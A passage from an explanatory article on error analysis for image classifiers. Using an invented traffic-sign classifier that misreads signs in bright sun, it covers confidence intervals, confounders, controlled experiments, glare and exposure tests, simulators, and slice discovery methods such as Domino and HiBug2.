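A confidence interval expresses that doubt. If engineers repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for error rates. With p for the share of wrong answers, n for the number of photographs and z = 1.96, its two ends are

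[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 120 errors in 500 this gives 20.5% to 27.9%. For 12 errors in 50, which is also 24%, it gives 14.3% to 37.4%.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small slices. If a model makes no mistakes on 20 photographs, p and the margin are both zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. They studied tests of language models, but the same arithmetic applies to traffic signs.

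Both formulas assume that the photographs are independent, but successive frames of the same sign are not, because they share the same glare. Suppose the 500 sunlit photographs show only 50 signs, ten frames each, and the model always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The company then has 12 failures in 50 signs, and the correct interval is the wide one, from 14.3% to 37.4%. Bowyer and colleagues discuss the same problem with exam questions that share a reading passage. They found that the standard correction for such clusters also gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data. The sign company can avoid most of this problem by counting each sign once.

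Testing many columns of a spreadsheet can also produce false alarms. Suppose the engineer compares 40 slices with the rest of the data and takes a gap seriously if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If none of the conditions has any effect, about two will still pass (40 × 0.05 = 2). If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

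One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which leaves 0.125% for each. A slice of 50 photographs with 9 errors, where the overall rate implies 4, is significant at the 5% level but not at the stricter one. The sunlit slice, with 120 errors against an expected 40, is easily significant at both.

The correction works only if the engineer counts every condition that anyone considered, including those dropped after a glance at the pictures. Few people keep such a count, and slice-finding algorithms can try far more candidates than a person would. A better safeguard is to test the suspicion on photographs that weren't used to form it.

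Ng recommends preparing for this by splitting a large development set in two. Engineers examine the pictures in the "Eyeball" set and use the "Blackbox" set only to measure error rates. To get 100 mistakes at an error rate of 8%, the sign company would put 1,250 random photographs in the Eyeball set and leave 3,750 in the Blackbox set. If later versions improve much faster on the Eyeball set than on the Blackbox set, the team has overfitted to the pictures it examined. Kuleshov lists this overfitting among the main limitations of error analysis.

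The engineer should first write down what counts as bright sun, for example direct sunlight on the face of the sign or the sun in the picture. Someone who doesn't work on the model then tags the Blackbox photographs without seeing the model's answers, because a person who knows that the model failed is more likely to notice glare. The gap will probably shrink a little on the new photographs, since a slice that stands out among 40 usually does so partly by chance. If the gap nearly vanishes, the engineer should drop the sunlight explanation.

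### When sunlight stands in for something else

A gap that survives this check is real, but sunlight may still not be its cause. Both halves of the development set came from the same cars on the same roads. Perhaps an old camera happened to do most of its driving in good weather. These invented figures would produce exactly the gap above:

| Camera (invented data) | Errors in bright sun | Errors in other light |
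|---|---|---|
| Old | 116 of 400 (29%) | 116 of 400 (29%) |
| New | 4 of 100 (4%) | 164 of 4,100 (4%) |
| Both | 120 of 500 (24%) | 280 of 4,500 (6.2%) |

With either camera, the classifier does equally well in sun and shade. The sunlit slice has a higher error rate only because 80% of its photographs came from the old camera, compared with 9% of the other photographs. Collecting more sunlit photographs would waste money, and the company should replace or clean the old camera instead.

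Statisticians call the camera a confounder. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues study the same problem in models that make predictions about people, such as their risk of disease. They show that even the best possible model can score differently on two groups when the groups contain different mixtures of easy and hard cases. One remedy they examine is to weight the examples so that the mixtures match. In the table, the engineer would weight the photographs taken in other light so that the old camera accounted for 80% of their total weight. The weighted error rate would then be 0.8 × 29% + 0.2 × 4% = 24%, the same as in the sun.

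Weighting becomes awkward when there are many possible confounders, because some combinations of camera, road and hour have hardly any photographs. Logistic regression handles several at once by fitting an equation of the form

log(q ÷ (1 − q)) = b₀ + b₁ × brightness + b₂ × speed + b₃ × size

where q is the probability that the model finds an object. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one factor while the others stay the same. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) fits such an equation to 53,091 objects filmed from a car. It puts the factors on a common scale, so that the coefficients for brightness, apparent speed and size are comparable, and it also reports detection rates for medium-sized objects in five bands of speed, with Wilson intervals.

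The analysis leaves out overexposed frames because there were too few of them. The sign company could easily have the same problem, since bright sun is rare in its data too. The study also measures brightness as an average over the whole frame, which is a poor guide to glare on any one object.

Neither method can adjust for something that nobody recorded, such as a dirty windscreen, or separate two conditions that always occur together. If the company drove into the sun only on one eastbound road in the morning, it cannot calculate whether the glare, the road or the hour caused the errors. Pfohl and colleagues add that comparisons between groups may be invalid when the data are a biased selection, unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. If the company's annotators threw away photographs they couldn't read, the development set is missing the worst glare,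 and the true gap is larger than 24% against 6.2%.

### Photographing the same sign with and without sun

An experiment avoids most of these problems. Zeller's rule for ordinary programs also applies here: a cause is something whose removal makes the failure disappear. The company can test sunlight this way by parking a car in front of a sign and photographing the sign in full sun, then again when a cloud blocks the sun.

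*PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency lights disturb driver-assistance systems, describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers mounted emergency lights on the roof of a grey Ford Fiesta and placed a phone five metres away. They filmed the car for 30 seconds from each of five angles with the lights on, and did the same with the lights off. The confidence of four object detectors tended to vary more when the lights were on. The car and the camera were the same in both conditions, so neither can explain the difference.

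Suppose the sign company photographs 80 signs in this way, choosing them before anyone has seen the model's answers.

| Result for each sign (invented data) | Number of signs |
|---|---|
| Right in sun and under cloud | 55 |
| Wrong in both | 3 |
| Wrong only in sun | 20 |
| Wrong only under cloud | 2 |

Only the 22 signs with different results in sun and cloud help show whether sunlight matters. If it made no difference, each of these signs would be equally likely to fail in either light, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2, in either direction, would occur in about one in 8,000 such experiments. The error rates are 29% in the sun and 6% under cloud, close to those in the development set, which suggests that the camera and the road contributed little to the original gap.

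A passing cloud makes a better comparison than waiting until evening, when the traffic and the colour of the light will also have changed. The eighty signs near one office may differ from signs in another country, so the result may not hold there. Even a perfect set of pairs doesn't show which effect of sunlight causes the errors. Direct sun can overexpose the sign, scatter inside the lens, cast a hard shadow across the lettering, or leave the face of the sign dark by shining from behind it. These effects need different remedies, so the engineer has to vary them separately.

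### Changing the exposure

Exposure is the easiest of these to test, because a photographer can change it without altering the scene. The company photographs each sunlit sign several times, letting less light reach the sensor each time. If the classifier classifies the darker pictures correctly, overexposure was probably the problem. If it still fails, glare and shadows are the next causes to test.

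Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, did this on a large scale. In a blacked-out room, they arranged 100 scenes of cups, ties, keyboards and other ordinary objects, and lit them with two LED panels at two levels, roughly those of an overcast day and of twilight. They photographed each scene with hundreds of combinations of shutter speed, aperture and sensor sensitivity, collecting 37,558 images. They then sorted the images by how many stops the exposure was from the best one, where each stop doubles or halves the light.

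In one study, all 23 image classifiers did best on pictures within two stops of the correct exposure, and underexposure did more harm than overexposure. When a classifier fails in bright sunlight, its pictures may therefore be too dark rather than too bright. A camera that darkens the whole frame because of a bright sky may leave a sign underexposed.

The experiment also explains why such weaknesses might go unnoticed. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found from the camera settings recorded in 13 widely used image collections that photographers had taken 50% to 80% of the pictures on automatic settings. Most of the pictures are therefore probably well exposed, and a model tested on similar pictures is rarely tested on badly exposed ones.

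The brightest light in SNAP was only as bright as an overcast day, and no lamp shone into the lens. The results therefore show how exposure affects a model, but not how glare or hard shadows do.

Less obvious details of a laboratory test, such as print size and camera zoom, can also distort its results. Researchers often print existing photographs and rephotograph the prints under controlled lamps, which is cheaper than collecting thousands of real objects. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) took 20 pictures from one such collection, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, and rephotographed them in four ways, changing only the print size and camera zoom. With automatic exposure, average accuracy ranged from 54% for small prints at a wide angle to 88% for large prints that filled more of the frame.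 Accuracy on the original collection's photographs of the same 20 pictures was 28%.

The set-up also changed the answer to the question the collection was meant to settle. Its creators had tested Lens, a method that picks the exposure at which the model is most confident. On the original photographs of these 20 pictures, Lens beat automatic exposure by 49% to 28%, but in all four new set-ups automatic exposure did slightly better. Choosing the best exposure for each picture after seeing the results still brought large gains, to between 79% and 96%, so exposure clearly mattered. Twenty pictures is a small sample, but a company that tests printed stop signs under a lamp should at least repeat the test with prints of another size before concluding that the light causes the errors.

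### Adding glare to existing photographs

Adding glare to existing photographs is easier than taking new ones. The company already has thousands that the classifier reads correctly, and a program can edit them all overnight. *FlareX* (2025), which introduces a new set of training images for removing lens flare, describes the usual method. Researchers collect flare patterns separately, by photographing or simulating them, and add them to clean pictures. They do this because matching pairs of real photographs with and without flare are extremely hard to collect. One early collection has 2,001 photographed patterns and 3,000 simulated ones.

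The engineer then counts how many correct answers become wrong. A comparison edit is essential, because any strange change to a picture might cause errors. For example, the engineer could place the same flare beside the sign instead of across it. If both versions cause equally many errors, the model may be reacting to the editing, or to bright patches anywhere in the picture. If only the flare across the sign causes errors, there is stronger evidence that glare is responsible.

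An edit changes a picture the camera has already taken, so it can't reproduce everything that happens when light reaches the sensor. Yuan and colleagues point out that it also can't recover information the camera didn't capture, such as the lettering on a badly overexposed sign. If an engineer darkens such a picture and the classifier fails, the engineer still doesn't know how it would classify a properly exposed one.

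Simple edits can also miss real weaknesses. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses a generative model to change one attribute of a medical image while keeping the patient's anatomy the same. These images revealed failures that ordinary changes in brightness and contrast often missed. The paper presents them as stress tests, which don't predict exactly how well a model will do in use. Likewise, if synthetic glare changes 15% of a model's answers, the company shouldn't expect 15% more errors on sunny days. The test shows that glare can cause the failure. To find out how often it does, the company would need real photographs, such as those in the GLARE collection of sunlit signs discussed later.

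### Moving the sun in a simulator

In a driving simulator, an engineer can put the sun anywhere without changing anything else. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this with CARLA, a widely used simulator. A simulated car drives towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five object detectors, all trained on the same general collection of photographs, each estimate the probability that the sign is there. The researchers set any probability below 0.20 to zero, then average the results. The car passes the test if the average reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needs to stop comfortably on a dry road.

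The first set of experiments had 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). Cloud, rain, fog, the sun's compass direction and its height each took three values, and the sign had four degrees of obstruction, from none to severe. Because the set includes every combination, an engineer can pick out scenarios that differ only in the position of the sun. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction, including signs with altered colours and textures.

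In clear weather with nothing in the way, the average probability passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance. Fog and the sun's height had the largest effects of all the weather settings. One of the detectors, YOLOv8, did worst when the fog was thickest and the sun was lowest.

The finding is mainly that detectors struggle in the dark, rather than in glare. The sun's lowest position in the first set was −10°, below the horizon, and the paper describes these scenes as night.

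The second set includes a scenario that the paper describes as severe glare, with the sun straight ahead of the car, but the stop sign in it also had altered colours, contrast and texture. At the stopping distance the average probability was about 0.40, far below the threshold. It was also about 0.40 for the same altered sign in clear weather with the sun high, at 75°. At 16.55 metres the two averages were about 0.40 and 0.42. This pair suggests that the alteration lowered the probability and that the glare added little or nothing to the effect at those distances. Even the glare scene had the sun at −10°, with lighting the paper calls dusk-like. None of the paper's simulated case studies shows an ordinary, unobstructed stop sign against the sun, which is the comparison the sign company would need.

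The company could run this test in an afternoon by keeping the sign, road and weather fixed, moving the sun in small steps from behind the car to straight ahead, and repeating this at several heights above the horizon. Trying every combination of settings quickly becomes impractical, though. A sixth weather variable with three values would have turned the 972 scenarios in Vassilev and colleagues' study into 2,916. They call this growth a basic limitation of their design and suggest random sampling, or a search that concentrates on the settings where the detectors already do badly.

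Shadows are worth testing separately. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CARLA to add 14 kinds of misleading pattern to road scenes, changing one factor at a time, and tested programs that find lane markings. Accuracy fell by 5.27% on average. Shadows reduced it the most, by up to 7.20%, probably because the edge of a shadow can look like a painted line. A shadow on a traffic sign is a different problem, but the result shows that sunlight can mislead a model even where nothing in the picture is too bright.

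Simulated results depend on how realistic the simulated images are. CARLA's images don't look like photographs, its weather effects are simplified, and its cameras produce sharp pictures even at high speed. Vassilev and colleagues therefore also drove a real car towards a stop sign at 10 and 25 miles per hour. In one run, the average probability dropped from about 0.85 to about 0.15 when the car was some ten metres away, much like the sudden drops in the simulator. In both runs a person was standing partly in front of the sign, so the runs support the findings about obstruction but don't test the effect of the sun.

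Simulators built for traffic signs can be more realistic. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) rendered 105,500 pictures of 211 German signs with realistic dirt and wear. Their software controls the lighting, errors in automatic exposure, lens flare and the shadows of trees, and records the settings for every picture. An engineer could vary the flare and keep everything else the same. Sielemann and colleagues tried this only with motion blur. As they increased it, a score for how reliably a classifier read the signs fell from 0.90 to 0.84.

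They also measured how much their rendered signs differ from real photographs. On a standard set of real photographs, a classifier trained on the rendered signs scored 98.3%, compared with 99.9% for one trained on real photographs. The classifier trained on real photographs scored only 89.4% on the rendered signs, or 87.4% with a faster rendering method. The sign company's model also learned from real photographs, so it might lose ten points in the simulator even before the engineer changes the sun's position. The engineer should therefore compare rendered signs in glare with rendered signs in plain daylight, never with real photographs.

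Sielemann and colleagues conclude that rendered images are already good enough for training, but that the requirements for testing are considerably higher because someone has to establish how an effect in the simulator relates to the same effect on the road. The company could do this with the 80 signs it photographed in sun and under cloud. An engineer can rebuild a few of them in the simulator with the sun in the same position and check whether the classifier fails on the same ones. If it does, the simulator is a reasonable guide to sun angles the cars have not yet encountered.

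## Finding failing groups that nobody has labelled

In the invented case, the engineer found the sunlight problem by looking at misread photographs and adding a column for it to a spreadsheet. This takes some luck, because the photographs have no "bright sunlight" tag, and a person who looks at a hundred of them may notice distant signs and town streets but not the light. Rare conditions are even harder to find, since one that accounts for 1% of the mistakes will appear in about one misread photograph in a hundred. Researchers have therefore written algorithms, called slice discovery methods, that search a model's results for failing groups nobody has labelled.

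### What the algorithm has to return

The classifier misread 256 of the 10,000 photographs in the invented development set. An algorithm that returned exactly those 256 would have found a group with an error rate of 100%, but the group would be useless. As Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, the engineer would learn nothing new from it. The group "photographs of town streets" has the opposite problem, because it is easy to understand but isn't a failing group.

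Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, therefore ask for two properties. The first is a systematic failure, by at least a margin ε:

accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside it − ε

The margin depends on the application, and the tests used 10 percentage points. The second property is coherence, meaning that the members of the slice share something that someone who knows the subject would recognise. No formula can check this directly, so the algorithms use substitutes, such as how similar the pictures are.

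The algorithm should also return a rule for deciding whether a new photograph belongs to the slice, so that the engineer can test the slice on photographs that were not used in the search.

### Grouping photographs by resemblance

Domino, a method that Eyuboglu and colleagues propose, has three steps. It first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar inputs lie close together. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions from the web. CLIP embeds text as well as pictures, and it places a picture near the words that describe it. A photograph of a stop sign in glare should therefore lie close to a phrase like "a sign in bright sunlight", even if nobody has tagged the photograph.

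The second step sorts the photographs into clusters with a mixture model, a statistical description of data as a blend of several groups. Each cluster has a size, a region of the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. A program adjusts all of these to make the following sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The first sum runs over the photographs and the second over the clusters Sⱼ. For photograph i, zᵢ is the embedding, yᵢ the true label and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction. The exponent γ sets the weight of the label and the prediction relative to resemblance.

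Suppose two clusters of equal size contain only stop signs. The classifier labels 1% of the signs in the first cluster, which shows plain daylight, as speed limits, and 40% of those in the second, which shows glare. A new photograph of a stop sign is only moderately bright, so its embedding is four times as likely in the daylight cluster, but the classifier has mislabelled it as a speed limit. If γ is 0, the prediction is ignored, and the photograph has an 80% probability of belonging to the daylight cluster. If γ is 1, the comparison is 4 × 0.01 against 1 × 0.4, and the photograph has a 91% probability of belonging to the glare cluster. A very large γ would group photographs almost entirely by label and prediction, and what they look like would have little effect.

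In the third step, Domino describes each cluster in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, leaving what distinguishes these stop signs from stop signs in general. It then picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands, so it can suggest glare only if the list includes a phrase about it.

To find out how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known failures from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had a data set, a model and at least one slice on which the model did badly. They created these weaknesses by making one kind of example rare, tying the label to some other feature, or giving one kind of example many wrong labels. The sunlit photographs, at 2% of the invented data, would be a rare slice.

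Domino recovered 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural photographs, its top-ranked phrase matched the name of the slice in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. The Stanford AI Lab blog post *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* notes that Domino still misses more than 60% of coherent slices. If Domino finds no problems in a model, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

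Sorting examples by true label and prediction is worth trying first. When the weakness came from a feature associated with the label, this simple baseline did better on natural photographs than Domino's mixture model. The sign company can do the sorting in a few minutes, and the stop signs that were classified as speed limit signs are a good place to start looking.

The Spotlight, an earlier method on which Domino builds, doesn't try to divide up the whole data set. D’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search for a single dense region where the model's loss is high. They use the classifier's own embedding, taken from its last layer before the output. Each photograph gets a weight

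kᵢ = max(1 − τ × ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where xᵢ is its embedding, μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ controls how narrow the beam is. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The program moves the centre and changes the width to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, while keeping the total weight above a minimum. Without that minimum, it could settle on the single worst photograph. To find the next failing region, it lowers the losses of the photographs it has already lit up and starts again.

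Users have to choose a spotlight's minimum size by hand. Spotlights covering 0.1% of the data were too small to have a recognisable theme, and those covering 10% included too many examples the model handled well. D'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% for images. On a collection of faces, one spotlight contained faces in profile, another young children, and a third faces that were shadowed or partly hidden. On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight unexpectedly consisted of reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently rated as negative.

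Searching the classifier's own embedding can miss failing groups, because photographs that share a property the network has learned to ignore may be scattered across the space. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP's embeddings with those of the classifier under test, the average score fell by nearly 15 points on natural photographs. The drop was much smaller when the weakness came from a feature tied to the label, presumably because a classifier that relies on such a feature has to represent it. A more recent method, MCSD, also searches an embedding but requires the failing group to be compact.

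### Generating the tags first

Both methods find a group first and describe it afterwards. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) argue in *HiBug2* that this order often produces groups with no clear theme, because the embedding mixes many properties together. Automatic descriptions can be nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". HiBug2 therefore tags every image before looking for failures.

The tags come from a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, that can also process images. The program prompts GPT to list properties of the main object, the background and the whole image, including its lighting. It also prompts GPT to describe how pairs of images differ, which can reveal properties nobody had thought of. GPT then assigns every image a value for each property.

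The next problem is the number of combinations. With 72 properties of four values each, there are about 3.8 million ways to combine three of them. HiBug2 avoids checking most of them because it ignores every group with fewer than ten images, and a combination can't contain more images than any of its parts. If only six photographs show a sign in snow, the program can skip signs in snow at night and every other combination that includes signs in snow. This made the search 115 times faster than checking every combination of three properties, and 510 times faster for four.

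On pictures of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 slices where the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-18 was at least 20 percentage points below its average. One slice consisted of white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the model confused with polar bears. But a list of 1,086 problems is hard to use, and because HiBug2 tried so many combinations on groups as small as ten images, some of the slices probably had low accuracy by chance.

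Chen and colleagues also compared the slices on which different models did worst. Among four object detectors, the worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average, but among three image classifiers the overlap was 31%. They conclude that the detectors failed on inputs that are hard for any model, while the classifiers' failures had more to do with their data. The sign company could make the same comparison by running a second, very different classifier on its photographs. If both fail in bright sun, glare may be hard for any model. But if both learned from the same photographs, gaps in those photographs could also explain the shared failure.

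Safety experts for self-driving cars already list the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Gannamaneni and colleagues take the properties from this list, rather than letting a program choose them, so that engineers can act on the slices. CLIP assigns the tags, and a search algorithm called SliceLine ranks the combinations with the most serious errors.

Automatic tags are often wrong, and wrong tags make a weakness look milder than it is. Suppose CLIP tags 250 of the company's 10,000 photographs as sunlit, but only 150 of them are, and it misses the other 50 sunlit ones. The classifier's error rate on the tagged photographs would be 18.8%, well below the true 30%, because the 100 wrongly tagged ones are easy to read. An engineer who has checked a sample of the tags by hand can correct for this:

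true error rate = [a × q − b × (1 − p)] ÷ (p + q − 1)

Here a is the error rate on photographs with the tag (18.8%), and b is the rate on those without it (2.14%). The share of tagged photographs that are sunlit is p (60%), and the share of untagged photographs that aren't is q (99.5%). The formula gives an error rate of 30% on sunlit photographs.

Using CLIP to find sunlit photographs works only if the classifier does equally badly on the ones CLIP finds and the ones CLIP misses. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always so, which is unsurprising because small, dark or half-hidden objects are hard for both models. CLIP also tagged the age and gender of people in portraits well, but did worse with pedestrians in street scenes. Traffic signs photographed from a moving car are more like the pedestrians, so CLIP may do worse on them too.

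Tags are poor at describing relationships between things. "Bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't convey "bicycle partly hidden by a person", and no simple tag covers a dumpster that looks like a truck. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes each suspected weakness in a full phrase. One language model proposes phrases, based partly on general knowledge about what makes the task hard and partly on descriptions of the images. A second model checks whether the phrase fits each object, and the program converts how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" into a score between 0 and 1. If the phrase describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. "Very distant cars" failed this test because the errors followed no consistent trend.

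Zhang and colleagues tested GH-ESD on object detector failures that three researchers had sorted into 21 slices. On average, 73% of the ten objects GH-ESD ranked as the best matches for a slice belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD also produced a much shorter list, with 102 slices against 3,666. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because they had replaced all errors outside the known slices with correct answers, leaving no stray errors to interfere with the search.

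Most of the success came from the language model's general knowledge. The phrases it proposed without seeing any images scored 62% on their own, while those drawn from the images scored only 21%. This suggests that an easy first step for an engineer at the sign company is to ask a language model what makes traffic signs hard to recognise. The list will almost certainly include low sun.

### Changing concepts inside the model

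All these methods describe the photographs on which a model fails, but the description may have little to do with why it fails. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to the reason by using a concept bottleneck model, a network that first estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present and then chooses its answer from those estimates alone. A sign classifier's list might include "red", "octagon" and "white border".

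Because the answer depends only on the concepts, an engineer can overwrite one and see how the answer changes. CB-SLICE sets each concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. It keeps the most influential concepts and groups the misclassified images by the network's confidence in each of those concepts. To describe a group, it overwrites the concepts again and picks those that most affect whether an image belongs to that group.

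In one experiment, a network had to add two handwritten digits. One slice contained pairs in which the network mistook a 3 on the right for a 2, so it had a concept wrong. In another, it had both concepts right, recognising each digit as a 1, but still got the sum wrong because the combination was rare. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red in the training data, and the network failed on the few that weren't red.

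The sign company would want to know which of two problems it has. Glare might hide the corners of a stop sign, so that the network doesn't detect an octagon. Or the network might detect a white octagon but fail to classify it as a stop sign, because every octagon in the training set was red. More photographs of white-looking stop signs should help in the second case, but they may not in the first if the corners aren't visible in the picture.

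Somebody has to supply the concepts and label the training images with them, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or incomplete concepts may weaken the method. If the list of concepts omits "glare", no slice can mention it. The company would also have to train a new network, which might fail differently from the classifier already in its cars.

### Choosing a tool by its published score

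The published comparisons are a poor guide to which method is best. Waterbirds is a standard test collection in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so models fail on the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 with an ordinary network. Both used the same measure, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the true failing group. Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training set, where the exceptions are rare, and that may explain some of the difference.

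The Spotlight's scores vary just as much. It scored 0.05 or less on Waterbirds in Konforti and colleagues' tests, and it also lagged behind in the Domino paper's tests. D'Eon and colleagues wrote that the Domino comparison didn't match their own experience, and they suspected that the program had moved the spotlight in steps that were too small. In their own test, they had given random labels to 50 images of one kind, such as Chihuahuas, so that the model's answers would count as wrong. They then ran the Spotlight without retraining the model. It usually found most of the 50 and included relatively few other images.

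The sign company can copy this test. An engineer picks 50 photographs with something in common, such as signs behind branches, scrambles their labels in a copy of the data and runs the tool. If the tool can't find the planted failure, it is unlikely to find one that nobody knows about.

The measure is also computed from only ten images, so a tool that found ten sunlit photographs and missed the other 190 would get a perfect score.

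### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is a set of pictures that a person still has to interpret. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people interpret slices correctly. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, on its results for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they drew random sets of misclassified images.

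Fifteen computer science students each looked at twelve sets of 20 images and described the kind of image the model did badly on. They didn't know where each set came from. The researchers then searched for new images that matched each description, measured the model's accuracy on them, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check.

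| Source of the 20 images | Images that fitted the description | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |

Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were still wrong. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors was small enough to be due to chance.

The most important finding is that more coherent sets of images were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. The students found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, and the two algorithms produced almost equally coherent slices. But when at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on the two algorithms.

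Johnson and colleagues think this follows from how the algorithms work. They search for errors, so they tend to select a group's failures and leave out its successes. Suppose a tool shows the sign engineer 20 misread stop signs, 17 of them next to trees, and the engineer describes the group as "signs near trees". The classifier may well read thousands of other signs near trees correctly, but a tool that searches for errors is unlikely to show them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should be designed to find such counterexamples.

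People also described the same slice differently. Three students described each slice, and for slices from the two algorithms, all three gave the same description only a quarter of the time and three different descriptions 30% of the time. A company could use these differences by having several people describe a slice independently and testing every description.

The participants were students looking at familiar objects, and experts might do better in their own field. When d'Eon and colleagues ran the Spotlight on chest X-rays, they could identify groups of images with very high contrast or a letter "R" at the side, but they lacked the medical knowledge to tell whether the images in other groups had anything in common.

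Few people seem to use these tools. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations, all with at least three years' experience in industry or the public sector. They asked each one to decide whether the same imaginary model was ready. An intern had built it using pictures from the web, to tell blind people which room they are in. The researchers had hidden several problems in the example. For instance, the web pictures were sharp and professional, but the users would photograph ordinary rooms with simple cameras.

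Almost everyone started with the accuracy figures and the table of which rooms the model confused. Only two suggested that conditions such as brightness might differ when the model was in use. One of them said that the training images were "always very bright" and that a phone picture on a cloudy day would be much darker. Three quarters of the more experienced practitioners didn't mention looking for failures that the figures didn't show until the interviewer prompted them.

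None of the 18 practitioners mentioned a slice discovery method. The research tools they used were mainly saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an answer. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to practitioners not knowing about the other tools. When practitioners had a theory about a failure, most changed something, retrained the model and checked whether it improved. Only three tested the theory directly, for example by covering part of an image and checking whether the answer changed. The interviews took place before HiBug2 and the other recent methods appeared, and people may not run a real project the way they describe an imaginary one. Still, a company that relies on its engineers' habits will probably miss a problem like misclassification in bright sunlight until a customer encounters it.

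### Tags, an algorithm or reading by hand

The choice between reading mistakes by hand and grouping them with an algorithm should depend largely on how many there are. The invented development set has 256 mistakes, and at a minute each, an engineer could read them all in a little over four hours. About a quarter are sunlit, so an engineer who is alert to lighting would almost certainly notice them. An algorithm would save little time on a set this small. If the company collected a million photographs from its cars, the same error rate would produce about 26,000 mistakes, which would take more than 400 hours to read. An algorithm that sorted them into groups would then be well worth running.

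An algorithm also becomes more useful once the obvious problems are fixed. The remaining failures are likely to be rare, or to involve combinations, such as a dirty sign at dusk, that people seldom think of and a small random sample seldom contains.

Predefined tags are best for conditions that the company already knows it must handle. A car maker will want an error rate for rain, darkness and low sun in every version of the model, whether or not those conditions stood out among the latest mistakes. Some tags take little effort to produce. If the camera recorded the time, place and direction of travel, a program can calculate the sun's position in each photograph, and weather records can help show whether it was behind clouds. Such a tag doesn't rely on CLIP or GPT to interpret the picture, so it is less likely to be wrong on the photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

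The company can combine these approaches by giving an engineer the list of tags, a language model's suggestions and a few of the algorithm's slices before the reading starts. Any new suspicion needs the same check on fresh photographs as one formed by hand, and the check must include correctly classified photographs that fit the description.

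## From the failing group back to the training data

After the company confirms that sunlight causes the errors, the engineers still need to know why the model didn't learn to read signs in the sun. The cause is usually in the training data. The training set may contain too few sunlit photographs, or their labels may be wrong. The model may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training set but not in use. Or the photographs may not contain enough information to identify the sign. Adding sunlit photographs would probably help if there were too few, but it wouldn't help if the signs were unreadable, and it could strengthen a shortcut.

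### Four causes and their signs

The engineer can start by measuring the error rate on the sunlit photographs in the training set. If the classifier misreads 1% of these but 30% of the sunlit photographs in the development set, it has learned the training photographs without learning to read signs in glare generally. One would expect this if the training set had too few sunlit photographs.

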